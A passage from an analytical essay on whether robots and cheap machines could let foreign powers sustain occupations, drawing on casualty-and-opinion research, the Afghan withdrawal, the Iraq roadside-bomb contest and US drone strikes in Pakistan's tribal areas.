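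Casualties explain the final decision to leave much less well. When Joe Biden announced the withdrawal on 14 April 2021, no American had died in combat in Afghanistan for fourteen months, according to Good Morning America's *As US troops prepare to pull out, a look at the war*. The 13 Americans killed there in 2021 all died later, when a suicide bomber attacked Kabul airport during the evacuation.

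The lull in attacks on American troops was part of a bargain, however. In February 2020 the Trump administration promised to withdraw all its troops by 1 May 2021 if the Taliban stopped attacking them. The Taliban did so, while stepping up attacks on Afghan forces and civilians. Biden argued that if he broke the deal, the attacks would resume and he would have to send thousands more troops. So fear of future deaths had some influence on the decision to leave. Replacing the soldiers with robots would have weakened the Taliban's bargaining position, because the safety of American soldiers was one of the main things it had to offer.

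The United States had also gone a long way towards fighting without its own soldiers. According to Gollob and O'Hanlon's tables, about 10,900 Afghan soldiers and police died in 2019, or roughly 450 for every American who died. From 2013 on, more contractors than American soldiers died each year, and most of those contractors were Afghans. Robots are supposed to make it possible for an occupier to lose hardly any of its own troops, and by 2019 the United States was already close to that.

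### Cost, prospects and priorities

Between 2010 and 2018, annual deaths fell by 97 percent, but annual spending fell by only about half. The cost per soldier in the country rose from about 1.1 million dollars in 2011 to 2.6 million in 2018. Aid to the Afghan forces explains little of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. War Costs, Casualties, and Personnel Levels Since 9/11*, that aid was 9 percent of spending on Afghanistan in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, and most war spending in those years went to operating American forces in and around the country. Even a small force needs airfields, aircraft, intelligence and a long supply line.

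In fiscal year 2023, with no troops left in Afghanistan, the Pentagon still attributed 17.9 billion dollars of spending to the country, about half of what it had spent in 2018 with 14,000 soldiers there. The mission included operating from outside the country to watch for terrorists and strike them.

Estimates of the war's cost that include more than Pentagon spending are much higher. The *Report to the United States Congress* (2021) by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) compares the Pentagon's total at the time, $825 billion, with $2.26 trillion from Brown University's Costs of War project. The university's figure includes $530 billion in interest on borrowed money and $296 billion for veterans' care. Robots would save most of the money spent on veterans, and more later, since soldiers need care for decades. They would reduce the interest only if they also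 made the war cheaper.

The United States could still have afforded to stay. Forty billion dollars a year was about a twentieth of its defence budget. Before the withdrawal, Brookings' *5,000 troops for 5 years* argued that a small force was sustainable in strategic, military and budgetary terms. It noted that the Afghan government held every major and mid-sized city and that nobody had attacked the United States from Afghan soil again.

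But the spending no longer seemed to produce progress. The Afghan government controlled or influenced 72 percent of the country's districts in late 2015 and 54 percent three years later. Biden said in his April speech, published by the think tank Defense Priorities as *Annotated remarks by President Biden on the way forward in Afghanistan* (2021), that endless American force could not create or sustain a durable Afghan government. He also said that the original aim, to stop attacks on the United States from Afghanistan, had been met, and he wanted to turn to competition with China and to the pandemic. Several former senior officials later said in interviews for SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) that America's ambitious goals may never have been achievable with any strategy or amount of money.

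Public pressure seems to have mattered less. Knickmeyer (2021) observes in *Here's how much the war in Afghanistan cost* that ordinary Americans tended to forget about the war and that Congress oversaw it less closely than it had Vietnam. Biden had opposed the 2009 troop increase as vice-president, and as president he could act on that view.

### How much the public will bear

The political scientist John Mueller wrote the classic study of war deaths and public opinion, *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). He took polls that asked Americans whether the wars in Korea and Vietnam had been a mistake, and compared the answers with the number of American casualties up to that date. Support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold:

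*support = a − 15 × log₁₀(cumulative casualties)*

where *a* is a constant for each war. Going from 1,000 casualties to 10,000 therefore costs a government as much support as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The early losses do the most damage, and people who have turned against a war rarely come back.

Afghanistan fits this pattern fairly well. In January 2002 Gallup found that 6 percent of Americans thought sending troops had been a mistake. By early 2014, after more than 2,300 American deaths, the figure was 49 percent. It was 47 percent in July 2021, after seven years with few further American deaths. Opinion had stopped getting worse well before Biden decided to leave. If Mueller's curve holds, robots would have to remove nearly all casualties to make a large difference to public support, because cutting casualties by nine-tenths would restore only 15 points of support.

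Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler disputed the idea that the number of deaths drives public opinion. For *Success Matters* (2006), they reanalysed polls on Iraq and ran their own surveys from 2003 to 2004, asking people whether the war was right, whether it would succeed and how many more American deaths they would accept. Believing the war was right and expecting it to succeed both made people more willing to accept deaths, but expecting success mattered more. They also found that deaths hurt President Bush's approval in the year after the fall of Baghdad, when the outcome was in doubt, but not during the invasion.

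Their surveys have a weakness that the political scientist Adam Berinsky pointed out in *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007). People who support a war for other reasons, such as loyalty to the president's party, are likely to tell a pollster that it is going well. In Berinsky's experiment, telling people the true number of American deaths in Iraq did not change their support for the war. He argued that most people follow the politicians they already trust.

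Given these findings, robots would do less to keep an occupier in place than the casualty explanation suggests. Using them instead of soldiers would remove the deaths that Mueller counted, but a public that doubts the war can be won would still have a reason to end it.

### Algeria and Somalia

Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that a great power fighting insurgents in a distant country won't mobilise everything it has, because the insurgents can't invade it and its survival isn't at stake. The insurgents are fighting for their own country and will accept far greater losses. They don't need to win battles so long as they keep fighting until the great power's politicians, taxpayers and soldiers start to quarrel about the war. Robots would remove soldiers from that quarrel, but the insurgents would still have more at stake than the great power.

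In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom argued that democracies could often crush an uprising by being ruthless enough, but that educated citizens object both to losing their own sons and to what the army does to other people. The government has to listen because it needs those citizens as soldiers. The most worrying implication of his argument is that robots would reduce that need and make moral objections easier for the government to ignore, although voters, journalists and courts could still object.

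French Algeria was one of Merom's main cases. France kept more than 400,000 soldiers there, many of them conscripts. That was about 40 for every thousand inhabitants, twice the ratio that planners later quoted. By 1960 they had broken up most of the insurgent units inside the country. About 25,000 French soldiers died in eight years, and reports of torture turned many people in France against the war. In April 1961 President de Gaulle gave an economic reason for leaving, saying that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. France left the following year.

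In Somalia, 18 American deaths in one battle in October 1993 were enough to make the United States withdraw. President Clinton sent reinforcements but announced within days that all American troops would leave by the end of March 1994. The United States had gone there to protect food deliveries and had little at stake.

France accepted more than a thousand times as many deaths in Algeria, which it regarded as part of its own territory and where about a million Europeans lived. The number of deaths that will make an occupier leave evidently depends on how much it values the place. Robots would make the most difference in places like Somalia, where a government wants to act but won't accept any deaths among its own people.

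### How the Afghan forces collapsed

The Afghan army and police, which had nearly 300,000 members on paper, were supposed to allow American troops to leave. The United States spent almost 90 billion dollars on them and supplied more than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft. The Taliban captured its first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul nine days later.

SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) traces the immediate collapse to the decision to withdraw. Afghan soldiers had counted on American forces to prevent large-scale losses and to make the Afghan government pay their wages. They learned from the 2020 agreement that this protection was ending. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, the most in at least a decade, but far fewer after the deal.

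The Afghan air force was the government's greatest advantage over the Taliban, but nobody expected it to manage on its own before 2030. When the maintenance contractors left in May and June 2021, aircraft that needed repair stayed on the ground, as Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?* explains. The army depended on those aircraft because it couldn't move supplies fast enough by road, so units ran short of ammunition, food and water. The Taliban offered surrender terms to one district after another, and each surrender made the next more likely.

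PBS's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* reports that SIGAR told the Pentagon in January 2021 that the Afghan air force could not survive without American aid, training and maintenance.

SIGAR also lists older weaknesses, including corruption and a president who kept replacing commanders with loyalists. American troops fought better than the Afghans, so they often led missions themselves, which gave the Afghans less practice. An American-funded electronic pay system failed to keep out records of nonexistent soldiers. The Pentagon disputed some of the report's conclusions.

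An occupier that relied on robots would be safe from the kind of collapse the Afghan forces suffered, because robots need no pay and would not surrender in a deal with the Taliban. It would still depend on technicians, as the Afghan pilots did, and would have to be willing to keep sending them.

### Gartzke's warning about resolve

Gartzke thinks cheap robots could revive occupation, but he also gives the main reason to doubt that they would let an occupier win. He starts from a theory that many political scientists use to explain why wars happen. Fighting is very wasteful, so two sides that agreed on how a war would end could settle without fighting. Wars happen partly because the two sides disagree about how strong each of them is and how much each will endure, which they learn by fighting.

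A government shows that it cares about the outcome by putting its soldiers in danger. If it risks only machines, it shows that it is strong but gives little evidence of resolve. Its opponents may even conclude, often correctly in Gartzke's view, that it won't risk anything else and that it went to war only because machines let it avoid risking soldiers.

The weaker side has no reason to fight the machines in the open. It hides among civilians and waits, because time is the best test of whether the stronger side is committed. Such a war can go on for years without a decision. Great powers have sometimes put their troops in exposed bases to force a decisive battle, as France did at Dien Bien Phu and the United States at Khe Sanh, both in Vietnam. A robot garrison could not prove its owner's commitment this way, because it would put no soldiers in danger.

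Soldiers on patrol are now the nearest targets for insurgents. If robots replaced those soldiers, insurgents would achieve little by destroying machines that a factory could replace. They would instead attack leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually the occupier's civilians, shifting the danger to people who are easier to kill. Gartzke cites Somalia as evidence that modest human losses can persuade a half-committed power to leave.

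He expects the stronger side to attack civilians as well, because a population can refuse to give in even after its fighters have lost. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States built bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches. The crews could rarely hit a particular factory, Germany and Japan did not surrender, and the Allies went on to bomb whole cities.

Gartzke allows for exceptions. He expects opponents to give in or make a deal if they have little at stake or are unwilling to kill civilians. Nobody has yet fought a war without human combatants, so his argument rests on reasoning and analogies with older wars.

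### When patience is cheap

The obvious reply is that an occupier with cheap machines doesn't have to prove anything, because it can simply stay. A rough way to write the choice (a simplification, not Gartzke's own model) is that an occupier stays while

*V > M + H*

where *V* is what the territory is worth to it each year, *M* is the yearly cost of machines and staff, and *H* is the harm its opponents can do in a year, at the front or at home. Robots cut the part of *H* that consists of dead soldiers, and if they also make *M* small, an occupier with weak motives can outlast people with strong ones. Gartzke's reply would be that a power which came only because it was cheap has a small *V*, so it doesn't take much harm to tip the balance.

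The disagreement is then about whether insurgents can attack the occupier's civilians, and how the occupier responds if they do. The Taliban did not bomb American cities during the war. In March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people three days before an election, and the incoming government pulled Spain's 1,300 soldiers out of Iraq, as it had promised before the attack. Chechen attacks on a Moscow theatre in 2002 and a school in Beslan in 2004 did not make Russia leave Chechnya. The attacks of September 2001 led the United States to send troops into Afghanistan.

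Max Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, examined 28 groups and found that they had achieved only 7 percent of their policy goals. Those that mainly attacked civilians did worst, because their victims concluded that the groups wanted to destroy them and that concessions were pointless. Gartzke is probably right that insurgents would look for civilian targets, but it is much less certain that such attacks would make an occupier leave. They might lead the occupier to take harsher measures, which robots would make easier to carry out.

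Insurgents could also attack imported engineers, settlers and any remaining collaborators, who would be easier to reach than people in the occupier's own cities.

The occupier's resolve also matters to local collaborators. A clerk who thinks the occupier will leave next year has good reason to stay on good terms with the other side, as Afghan officers did in 2021. Putting soldiers in danger signals that a government will not leave lightly, and deploying machines is a weaker signal. Cheap machines could reassure the clerk in a different way, because everyone can see that keeping them there costs the occupier little. But if he expects software to replace him, neither soldiers nor machines will do much to win his loyalty.

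### Whether robots make leaders readier to fight

War weariness would matter less if robots also made governments quicker to start occupations. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested this by giving Americans descriptions of military operations that differed in the weapons used. They found more support for drone strikes than for sending ground troops. Other factors, such as the purpose of the operation, also affected opinion.

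For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with security professionals in which an opponent shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. The players were more willing to send drones on risky missions, but responded with less force when a drone was shot down. In June 2019, President Trump similarly called off strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone, saying that they would have killed about 150 people in response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This suggests that drones lead to more missions but fewer escalations, and supports Gartzke's view that destroying machines puts little pressure on their owner.

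RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, covers both land and air robots. It uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers in conflict over a third country, and finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering its economic cost or raising its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. In a survey of Russians, robotic weapons made no significant difference to support for a hypothetical intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence.

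Most of this research concerns a strike or the start of a war, whereas an occupier has to decide every year whether to stay. Using robots would eliminate soldiers' deaths, most of the need for recruits and much of the spending on veterans. With robots, the United States might well have stayed in Afghanistan past 2021, because the Taliban could no longer have threatened its soldiers. It would still have lacked a government that Afghans would defend and a convincing explanation of what another twenty years would achieve, but fewer Americans would have asked for that explanation if no soldiers were dying.

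## Iraq, 2003 to 2011: how insurgents adapted to better technology

Robots would keep an occupier's soldiers out of danger only while insurgents lacked a cheap way to defeat the robots. American forces in Iraq fought a long contest of this kind over roadside bombs. They had far more money and better engineers than the insurgents, and they bought jammers, armour and robots by the thousand. The United States was formally the occupying power until June 2004, and its troops stayed until December 2011 with the consent of the new Iraqi government.

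### The contest over roadside bombs

In the second week of the invasion, a taxi exploded at a checkpoint near Najaf and killed four American soldiers. By September 2007, insurgents had carried out more than 81,000 attacks with homemade bombs, according to *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007). These bombs had caused nearly two-thirds of American combat deaths.

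Insurgents set off many of the early bombs by radio, from a safe distance. The Americans fitted their vehicles with jammers that blocked the signal, but a jammed bomb stayed in the road and could still kill whoever came next. Insurgents changed frequencies, so the Americans needed new jammers, and also used triggers that needed no radio. By late 2008 the Pentagon's counter-bomb office had supplied more than 37,000 jammers, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008).

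Insurgents also adapted to better armour. Soldiers began by bolting scrap metal to their vehicles, the army sent heavier vehicles, and insurgents built more powerful bombs. Atkinson's *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (2007) opens with an attack on 3 August 2005, when a single bomb destroyed a 26-ton armoured carrier and killed 14 marines and their interpreter. The Pentagon later spent 22.7 billion dollars on vehicles designed to survive such blasts, according to the congressional auditor GAO. Smith's *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09* (2011) points out that the Pentagon had known about vehicles of this type for years before the invasion, so part of the delay came from slow institutions rather than missing technology.

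Bomb-disposal robots let a technician inspect a suspected bomb through a camera from behind cover. If the bomb exploded, the army lost a machine instead of a person. But the robots were useful only after somebody had spotted a bomb, they needed a trained team nearby, and they did not stop insurgents from planting more.

The table shows changes in the number of bombs and in funding for the counter-bomb office. The first two counts come from US Central Command, as given in OODA Loop's *The Evolution of Improvised Explosive Devices*, and the deaths in the last row come from CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010). The counts are not fully comparable because some include bombs that soldiers found before they exploded.

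| Period | Bombs in Iraq | Total for the counter-bomb office ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5,607 attacks | |
| 2005 | 10,953 attacks | |
| January 2006 | about 50 incidents a day | |
| Mid-2007 | about 100 incidents a day | nearly 10 |
| Late 2008 | far fewer than in 2007 | nearly 14 |
| 2010 | 8 Americans killed by autumn, against 40 in the same months of 2009 | more than 16 |

Better technology raised the number of attacks it took to cause one casualty in Iraq from 5 to 20, and the share of bombs that troops found and cleared from 40 to 60 percent, according to *How the IED Won* (2017) by Jason Shell, a navy bomb-disposal officer. That saved many lives. But bombs in the spring of 2007 were about six times as frequent as attacks in 2004, so even a fourfold gain in protection would not have kept casualties down. The House Armed Services Committee distrusted the ratio of attacks to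 casualties for this reason. Atkinson's totals also give only about four attacks for every American killed or wounded up to September 2007. Either most of the improvement came later, or Atkinson and Shell define attacks and casualties differently.

In Shell's example, a $265 bomb could disable a $525,000 vehicle. Even if that took twenty bombs, the insurgents would spend about a hundredth of what the Americans lost. The Americans tried to restrict the supply of bomb components, but the bombs became cheaper during the war while jammers and armour became more expensive.

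Shachtman's *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (2011) gives the jammers more credit, saying they eventually deprived the insurgents of the radio-controlled bomb. It puts their cost at over 17 billion dollars, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's figure of just over 16 billion for everything the counter-bomb office did up to 2009. In Afghanistan the same equipment achieved much less because insurgents there used simpler bombs, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*.

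### Why mechanised armies may learn less

The bombs also led troops who were supposed to protect the population to shut themselves in armoured vehicles and drive fast. This made them safer, but it cut them off from the people who knew who was planting the bombs.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, argue that modern armies generally have this problem. They collected 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and insurgents who used guerrilla tactics. They counted a war as a win if the government destroyed the insurgents' organisation or ended the war without making political concessions. Great powers won 81 percent of the wars before the First World War and 40 percent of those after it. The share won by other states fell similarly, from 80 to 33 percent.

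Their explanation runs as follows:

1. A nineteenth-century army took most of its food and fodder from the country it fought in. Its soldiers had to deal with local people every day, often brutally, and learned who held power and who was feuding with whom.
2. After 1917, armies replaced men with vehicles. They brought fuel and spare parts from home, lived on large bases and had fewer soldiers free to walk around.
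3. They therefore met fewer people and learned less, and could not tell insurgents from everyone else.
4. They punished the wrong people, which drove the undecided towards the insurgents.

To test this, Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in a state's army before each war. After 1917, the most mechanised quarter of armies were about half as likely to win as the least mechanised quarter, although the margin of error for this reduction ran from 7 to 89 percent. Foreign occupiers were about 59 percent less likely to win than governments fighting at home. States that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while those that did not won 41 of 103.

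They also compared two American divisions that served in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Patrols a day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Insurgent attacks a day | 5 | more than any other US division (average about 25) |
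| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

(The 4th Infantry's patrols include those of other units in its task force of 35,000.) The 101st received no tips from local people in May 2003 and about 370 a week by January 2004. The 4th Infantry arrested nearly 10,000 people during its tour, and the army's inspector general found that the division was "grabbing whole villages" because soldiers couldn't tell who mattered.

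The comparison is suggestive at best, because the 4th Infantry's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, and Wilson had been the 101st's chief of plans. The calm in the 101st's area also did not last. In November 2004, after a much smaller American force had taken over, insurgents attacked police stations across Mosul and most of the city's policemen deserted.

The statistics have weaknesses too. Governments may send helicopters to the wars that are already hardest to win, and an army's total stock of vehicles is a poor measure of how it used them in a particular war. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, studied 66 campaigns by foreign powers and found a smaller decline, from 72 percent success before 1946 to 48 percent afterwards. Smith and Toronto's 2010 reply, *It's All the Rage*, argued that mechanisation does not explain the outcomes at all.

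Iraq provides some of the best evidence against a strict version of the theory. The American brigade that worked with the first large Sunni uprising against al-Qaeda, in Ramadi in 2006, was a tank brigade, but its commander put his soldiers in small outposts inside the city. How an army uses its soldiers apparently matters more than how many vehicles it has, which is consistent with Lyall and Wilson's point about contact with the population.

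### Why violence fell in 2007 and 2008

In May 2007, 126 American soldiers and more than 1,700 Iraqi civilians died. By December the monthly deaths had fallen to 23 soldiers and about 500 civilians, and from mid-2008 they averaged fewer than 11 and about 200. None of the counter-bomb office's purchases in the previous four years had produced a comparable fall.

The first of three competing explanations is the surge, in which President Bush sent about 30,000 more soldiers and General David Petraeus moved troops out of large bases to live and patrol among the population. The plan called for one soldier for every 40 or 50 inhabitants, according to the Middle East Forum's *Assessing the Surge in Iraq*.

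The second is the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and many former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda. From 2007 the Americans paid them as local guards, called the Sons of Iraq. At the peak there were about 100,000 guards, most earning around $300 a month. Their pay came to about $360 million a year, less than a tenth of the counter-bomb office's budget.

The third explanation is that Sunni and Shia militias had already driven each other's communities out of mixed neighbourhoods, which left few targets for sectarian killing. In Baghdad, the high concrete walls that the Americans built to stop bombers separated the communities further.

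In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro checked whether violence fell when and where each of these explanations predicted. They used the American-led command's records of 193,264 violent incidents between 2004 and 2008, and interviewed 70 officers who had served in 22 of the 25 most violent districts.

Biddle and colleagues found little support for sectarian separation as the main cause of the fall in violence, because the pattern of killing did not suggest that the conflict had ended on its own by mid-2007. Separation also could not explain the fall in Anbar, where almost everyone was Sunni. The Awakening alone was not enough, since Sunni groups had tried to change sides before and al-Qaeda had crushed them when the Americans could not protect them. The surge alone was not enough either, because violence usually fell faster in an area once the Sons of Iraq had formed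 there. Biddle and colleagues think that without the Sons of Iraq, violence would have stayed very high until after the extra troops had gone home.

The Belfer Center's *Giving the Surge Partial Credit for Iraq's 2007 Reduction in Violence* explains that former insurgents told the Americans who the remaining insurgents were, where they hid and how they operated. In return, American firepower kept the informants alive. Biddle and colleagues conclude that Iraq offers no evidence that the same methods would succeed without a similar local movement.

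*Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, by Minkov and Tikuisis, disputes the timing, concluding from incident data that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of "Testing The Surge"* (2012) objects that Biddle and colleagues misread the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle for territory. A ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr in August 2007 also helped reduce the violence. If violence was already falling before the surge, the extra American troops deserve less credit, but the Awakening had begun in 2006 and could still have been one of the causes.

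The Sons of Iraq are evidence against the idea that an occupier can do without local people. The Americans had drones, cameras and the world's most advanced army, but they lacked people who could tell them who belonged to al-Qaeda. They got that knowledge by hiring locals, some of whom had recently been shooting at them.

Robots might still get some of this information by patrolling. The 101st lost 84 soldiers partly because they walked the streets, and a robot that spoke good Arabic could do that all day without risking anyone. If people talk to a patrol because it is there every day and can protect them, robots could replace much of what the foot patrols did. But Lyall and Wilson's interviewees thought that Iraqis also talked because the soldiers shared their risks, which robots do not. The Sons of Iraq were also fighting for power in their own towns, and would have had little reason to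 join an occupier that planned to govern those towns with machines.

The arrangement also had to survive after the Americans lost interest in it. The Iraqi government gave relatively few of the Sons of Iraq the permanent jobs it had promised, and arrested some of their leaders. In 2014, Islamic State, al-Qaeda's successor in Iraq, captured much of the Sunni north and west. *Pentagon Counter-IED Group Heads to Iraq as Attacks Surge* (Weisgerber, 2014) reports that the group's roadside bombs killed more than 800 people in one month that year.

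### Cheap drones

Insurgents have since acquired armed drones, which they can use to search for targets. By 2017, Islamic State was dropping grenades from hobby drones. In August 2025, Colombian rebels used a drone to bring down a police helicopter, killing at least twelve officers. Drones are now among the main weapons of the war in Sudan (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026, *Every War Is Now a Drone War*).

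The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 showed how much damage a weaker state can do. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still launched over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members, according to Paul Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Scharre argues that cheap drones and AI make small states and armed groups far more dangerous than their size suggests. In a Carnegie Endowment interview (2026), Steve Feldstein describes armies firing missiles worth half a million or a million dollars at drones that cost a small fraction of that.

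These wars are weaker evidence about occupation than they seem. Nobody occupied Iran, which kept its factories and launch sites. Foreign Affairs (2025) attributes about 80 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones, but Justin Bronk argues in the same magazine that small drones do so well there because neither side controls the air and both armies are stuck in front of fixed lines. An occupier would control the air and could search the ports for drone parts. However, searches didn't stop the supply of bomb components in Iraq, and hobby drones have many peaceful uses. Governments can also buy cheap drones. Myanmar's army bought many of them and retook several towns from rebels in 2025.

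A robot garrison would have no soldiers for insurgents to kill, so the contest would be mostly about money. Insurgents attacking 50,000-dollar robots with 500-dollar drones would come out ahead if more than one drone in a hundred destroyed a robot, but not if the occupier could cheaply shoot down nearly all of the drones.

### Whether machines could adapt faster than insurgents

The best reply to the Iraqi evidence is that the Americans adapted too slowly. The counter-bomb office aimed to develop a countermeasure within 4 to 12 months, and to deploy and assess it within 12 to 24 months. Insurgents could change a trigger much faster and share the idea over the internet. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt says in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that the whole system must observe, decide and update faster than its opponent's. If one robot encountered a new tactic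 in the morning, every robot in the country could receive a software update by evening.

A simple model shows how much this might matter. Suppose the occupier takes *r* months to counter a new method of attack, and the insurgents then take *i* months to find another. The share of the time in which they have a method that works is

*r / (r + i)*

With *r* at 12 months and *i* at 3, that is 80 percent of the time. If AI cut *r* to one week, the share would fall to about 8 percent. If the insurgents also used AI and needed only a week to find something new, it would rise again to 50 percent. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, calls this kind of race the Red Queen effect, in which both sides have to keep improving just to stay level. Feldstein says in his Carnegie Endowment interview that Russia first fell behind Ukraine in drones and then quickly copied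 it.

The model overstates the occupier's advantage in one respect, because software can't fix everything. A robot with a weak joint or a blind spot needs a new part, which somebody has to make and fit on thousands of machines. In a separate study, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions whether the American military can transform itself with AI in the near future, especially where AI has to work in physical systems. But AI can also speed up design and testing, and a power with a very large lead might keep its best systems out of the insurgents' hands. Such a power could well come out ahead in a contest between its machines and homemade weapons.

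Faster updates would help robots survive ambushes, but the occupier would still have to identify which of the people watching were insurgents who had planned them. The Americans solved this problem in 2007 with the help of Iraqis. AI might solve it using phone records, cameras and the movements of everyone in the city, and then the occupier would no longer need informers.

Three measurements would show which side is right. The first is how long a new defence keeps losses down before they return to their earlier level, and whether that period gets longer as machines become more autonomous. The second is how much insurgents must spend to destroy a dollar's worth of the occupier's equipment. The third, and most telling, is the share of arrests that catch the right person in a district where the occupier has no paid informants or local fighters. If a force kept that share high for a year or two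 while attacks fell, it would have done what the Americans in Iraq never managed without local help.

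## Pakistan's tribal areas, 2004 to 2018: what drone strikes did to armed groups

From 2004 to 2018 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) watched Pakistan's tribal areas from the air and used drones to fire missiles at people it believed to be militants. The United States had almost no soldiers there, whereas in Iraq it had well over 100,000 and still depended on Iraqis to identify insurgents. The drone campaign is the longest example of what machines can do to armed groups from a distance, although the United States was not trying to occupy the area.

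The tribal areas were seven districts, called agencies, along the Afghan border. They covered about 27,000 square kilometres and had more than three million inhabitants, nearly all Pashtuns. The British had governed them through political agents and tribal chiefs and never subdued the population, as Johnston and Sarbahi explain in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016). Pakistan kept most of this system after independence, so even its own government administered little there.

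The CIA had three main targets. Al-Qaeda had fled to the tribal areas from Afghanistan after 2001 and probably had a few hundred members in Pakistan. The Haqqani network fought American troops across the border in Afghanistan. The Pakistani Taliban, which is separate from the Afghan Taliban, formed in 2007 to overthrow Pakistan's government.

| Period | Drone strikes | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | 6 | First strike in June 2004 |
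| 2007 | 5 | About 40 militant leaders form the Pakistani Taliban |
| 2008 | about 36 | The United States greatly expands its surveillance |
| 2009 | 53 | A strike kills Baitullah Mehsud, leader of the Pakistani Taliban |
| 2010 | 122 | |
| 2011 | 73 | |
| 2012 | 48 | |
| 2013 | about 27 | Pakistan withdraws its consent; a strike kills Mehsud's successor, Hakimullah Mehsud |
| 2014 | about 23 | Pakistan's army begins a ground offensive in North Waziristan |
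| 2015–2018 | just over 20 | |

(Databases differ slightly on the number of strikes in most years.)

Estimates of the dead differ much more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London counted about 2,500 to 4,000 deaths, including 424 to 969 civilians. The New America Foundation in Washington counted roughly 250 to 300 civilian deaths, and a similar number of dead it could not classify. The American government admitted to between 64 and 116 civilian deaths from 2009 to 2015, a figure that also covered Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

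Both databases rely on news reports, often the same ones, because few outsiders could visit the sites. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) gives several reasons to distrust all the counts. American officials tended to assume that any man of military age was a militant. Armed groups often sealed strike sites off from witnesses, and Pakistani media commonly printed high civilian casualty counts without evidence. According to *Double Standards* (2021), President Obama ordered in 2013 that strikes outside declared war zones go ahead only with "near certainty" that no civilian would die.

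### What a strike depended on

Firing the missile was the last step in a longer process.

1. Pakistan let the drones in. It allowed them to fly over some areas and not others, and until late 2011 some of them used an airbase in the south-west of the country. After that they flew from Afghanistan.
2. Somebody supplied a lead. Pakistani intelligence officers shared information about the population, informants reported who was staying where, and American agencies intercepted calls and tracked phones.
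3. Drones followed the suspect to learn his routine and find his contacts. A researcher who interviewed more than 60 people from North Waziristan wrote in Common Dreams (2012) that as many as six drones hovered over a village at once, and that people heard them day and night.
4. Analysts judged whether he was the right man, and officials decided whether to kill him.
5. An armed drone had to be within reach. Some drones carried no weapons, clouds could hide the target, and other wars competed for the aircraft. If he drove off in the meantime, the Americans had to find him again.

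Machines did the visual surveillance, the shooting and much of the eavesdropping. But Pakistan provided consent, an airbase and population data, and informants served as local collaborators. Armed groups killed people they suspected of informing. Pakistan's army was a less reliable partner. According to *Drones versus Suicide Bombers, and the Mirage of the Islamic Emirate*, it tolerated the strikes but also tolerated hostile Taliban factions, because the resulting disorder let it pursue its interests in Afghanistan.

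Whether the Pakistani results extend to occupation without collaborators depends mainly on how much this help mattered. Johnston and Sarbahi emphasise the technology. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas had argued that a force which does not control a place lacks the information to identify its enemies, so it tends to hit people indiscriminately. Johnston and Sarbahi think drones and phone tracking changed this by giving the Americans information that once required troops on the ground.

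In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Asfandyar Mir gives Pakistan more of the credit, writing that the CIA could regularly find its targets because Pakistani intelligence gave it extensive covert support. In Yemen, where the local state could give much less help, the United States struggled to learn about the population or act on what it knew. But until 2013 it also failed to keep drones over the target areas, and its rules on strikes were stricter than in Pakistan. The Yemen case therefore doesn't show whether enough drones would have made up for a weak partner.

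### Fewer attacks where the drones flew

Any study of the strikes has to account for the possibility that the Americans struck because they expected an attack. If they did, a simple comparison could make drones appear to cause violence they were meant to prevent.

Johnston and Sarbahi tried to get around this by comparing individual weeks in each of the seven agencies, from January 2007 to September 2011. They argue that the exact week of a strike depended largely on chance, such as cloud cover, the availability of drones or an official's work schedule. Their basic equation is

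*attacks = a + b × strikes + h + error*

where *a* allows for lasting differences between agencies, such as terrain, *h* allows for anything that affected all of them in the same week, and *b* is the effect of one more strike.

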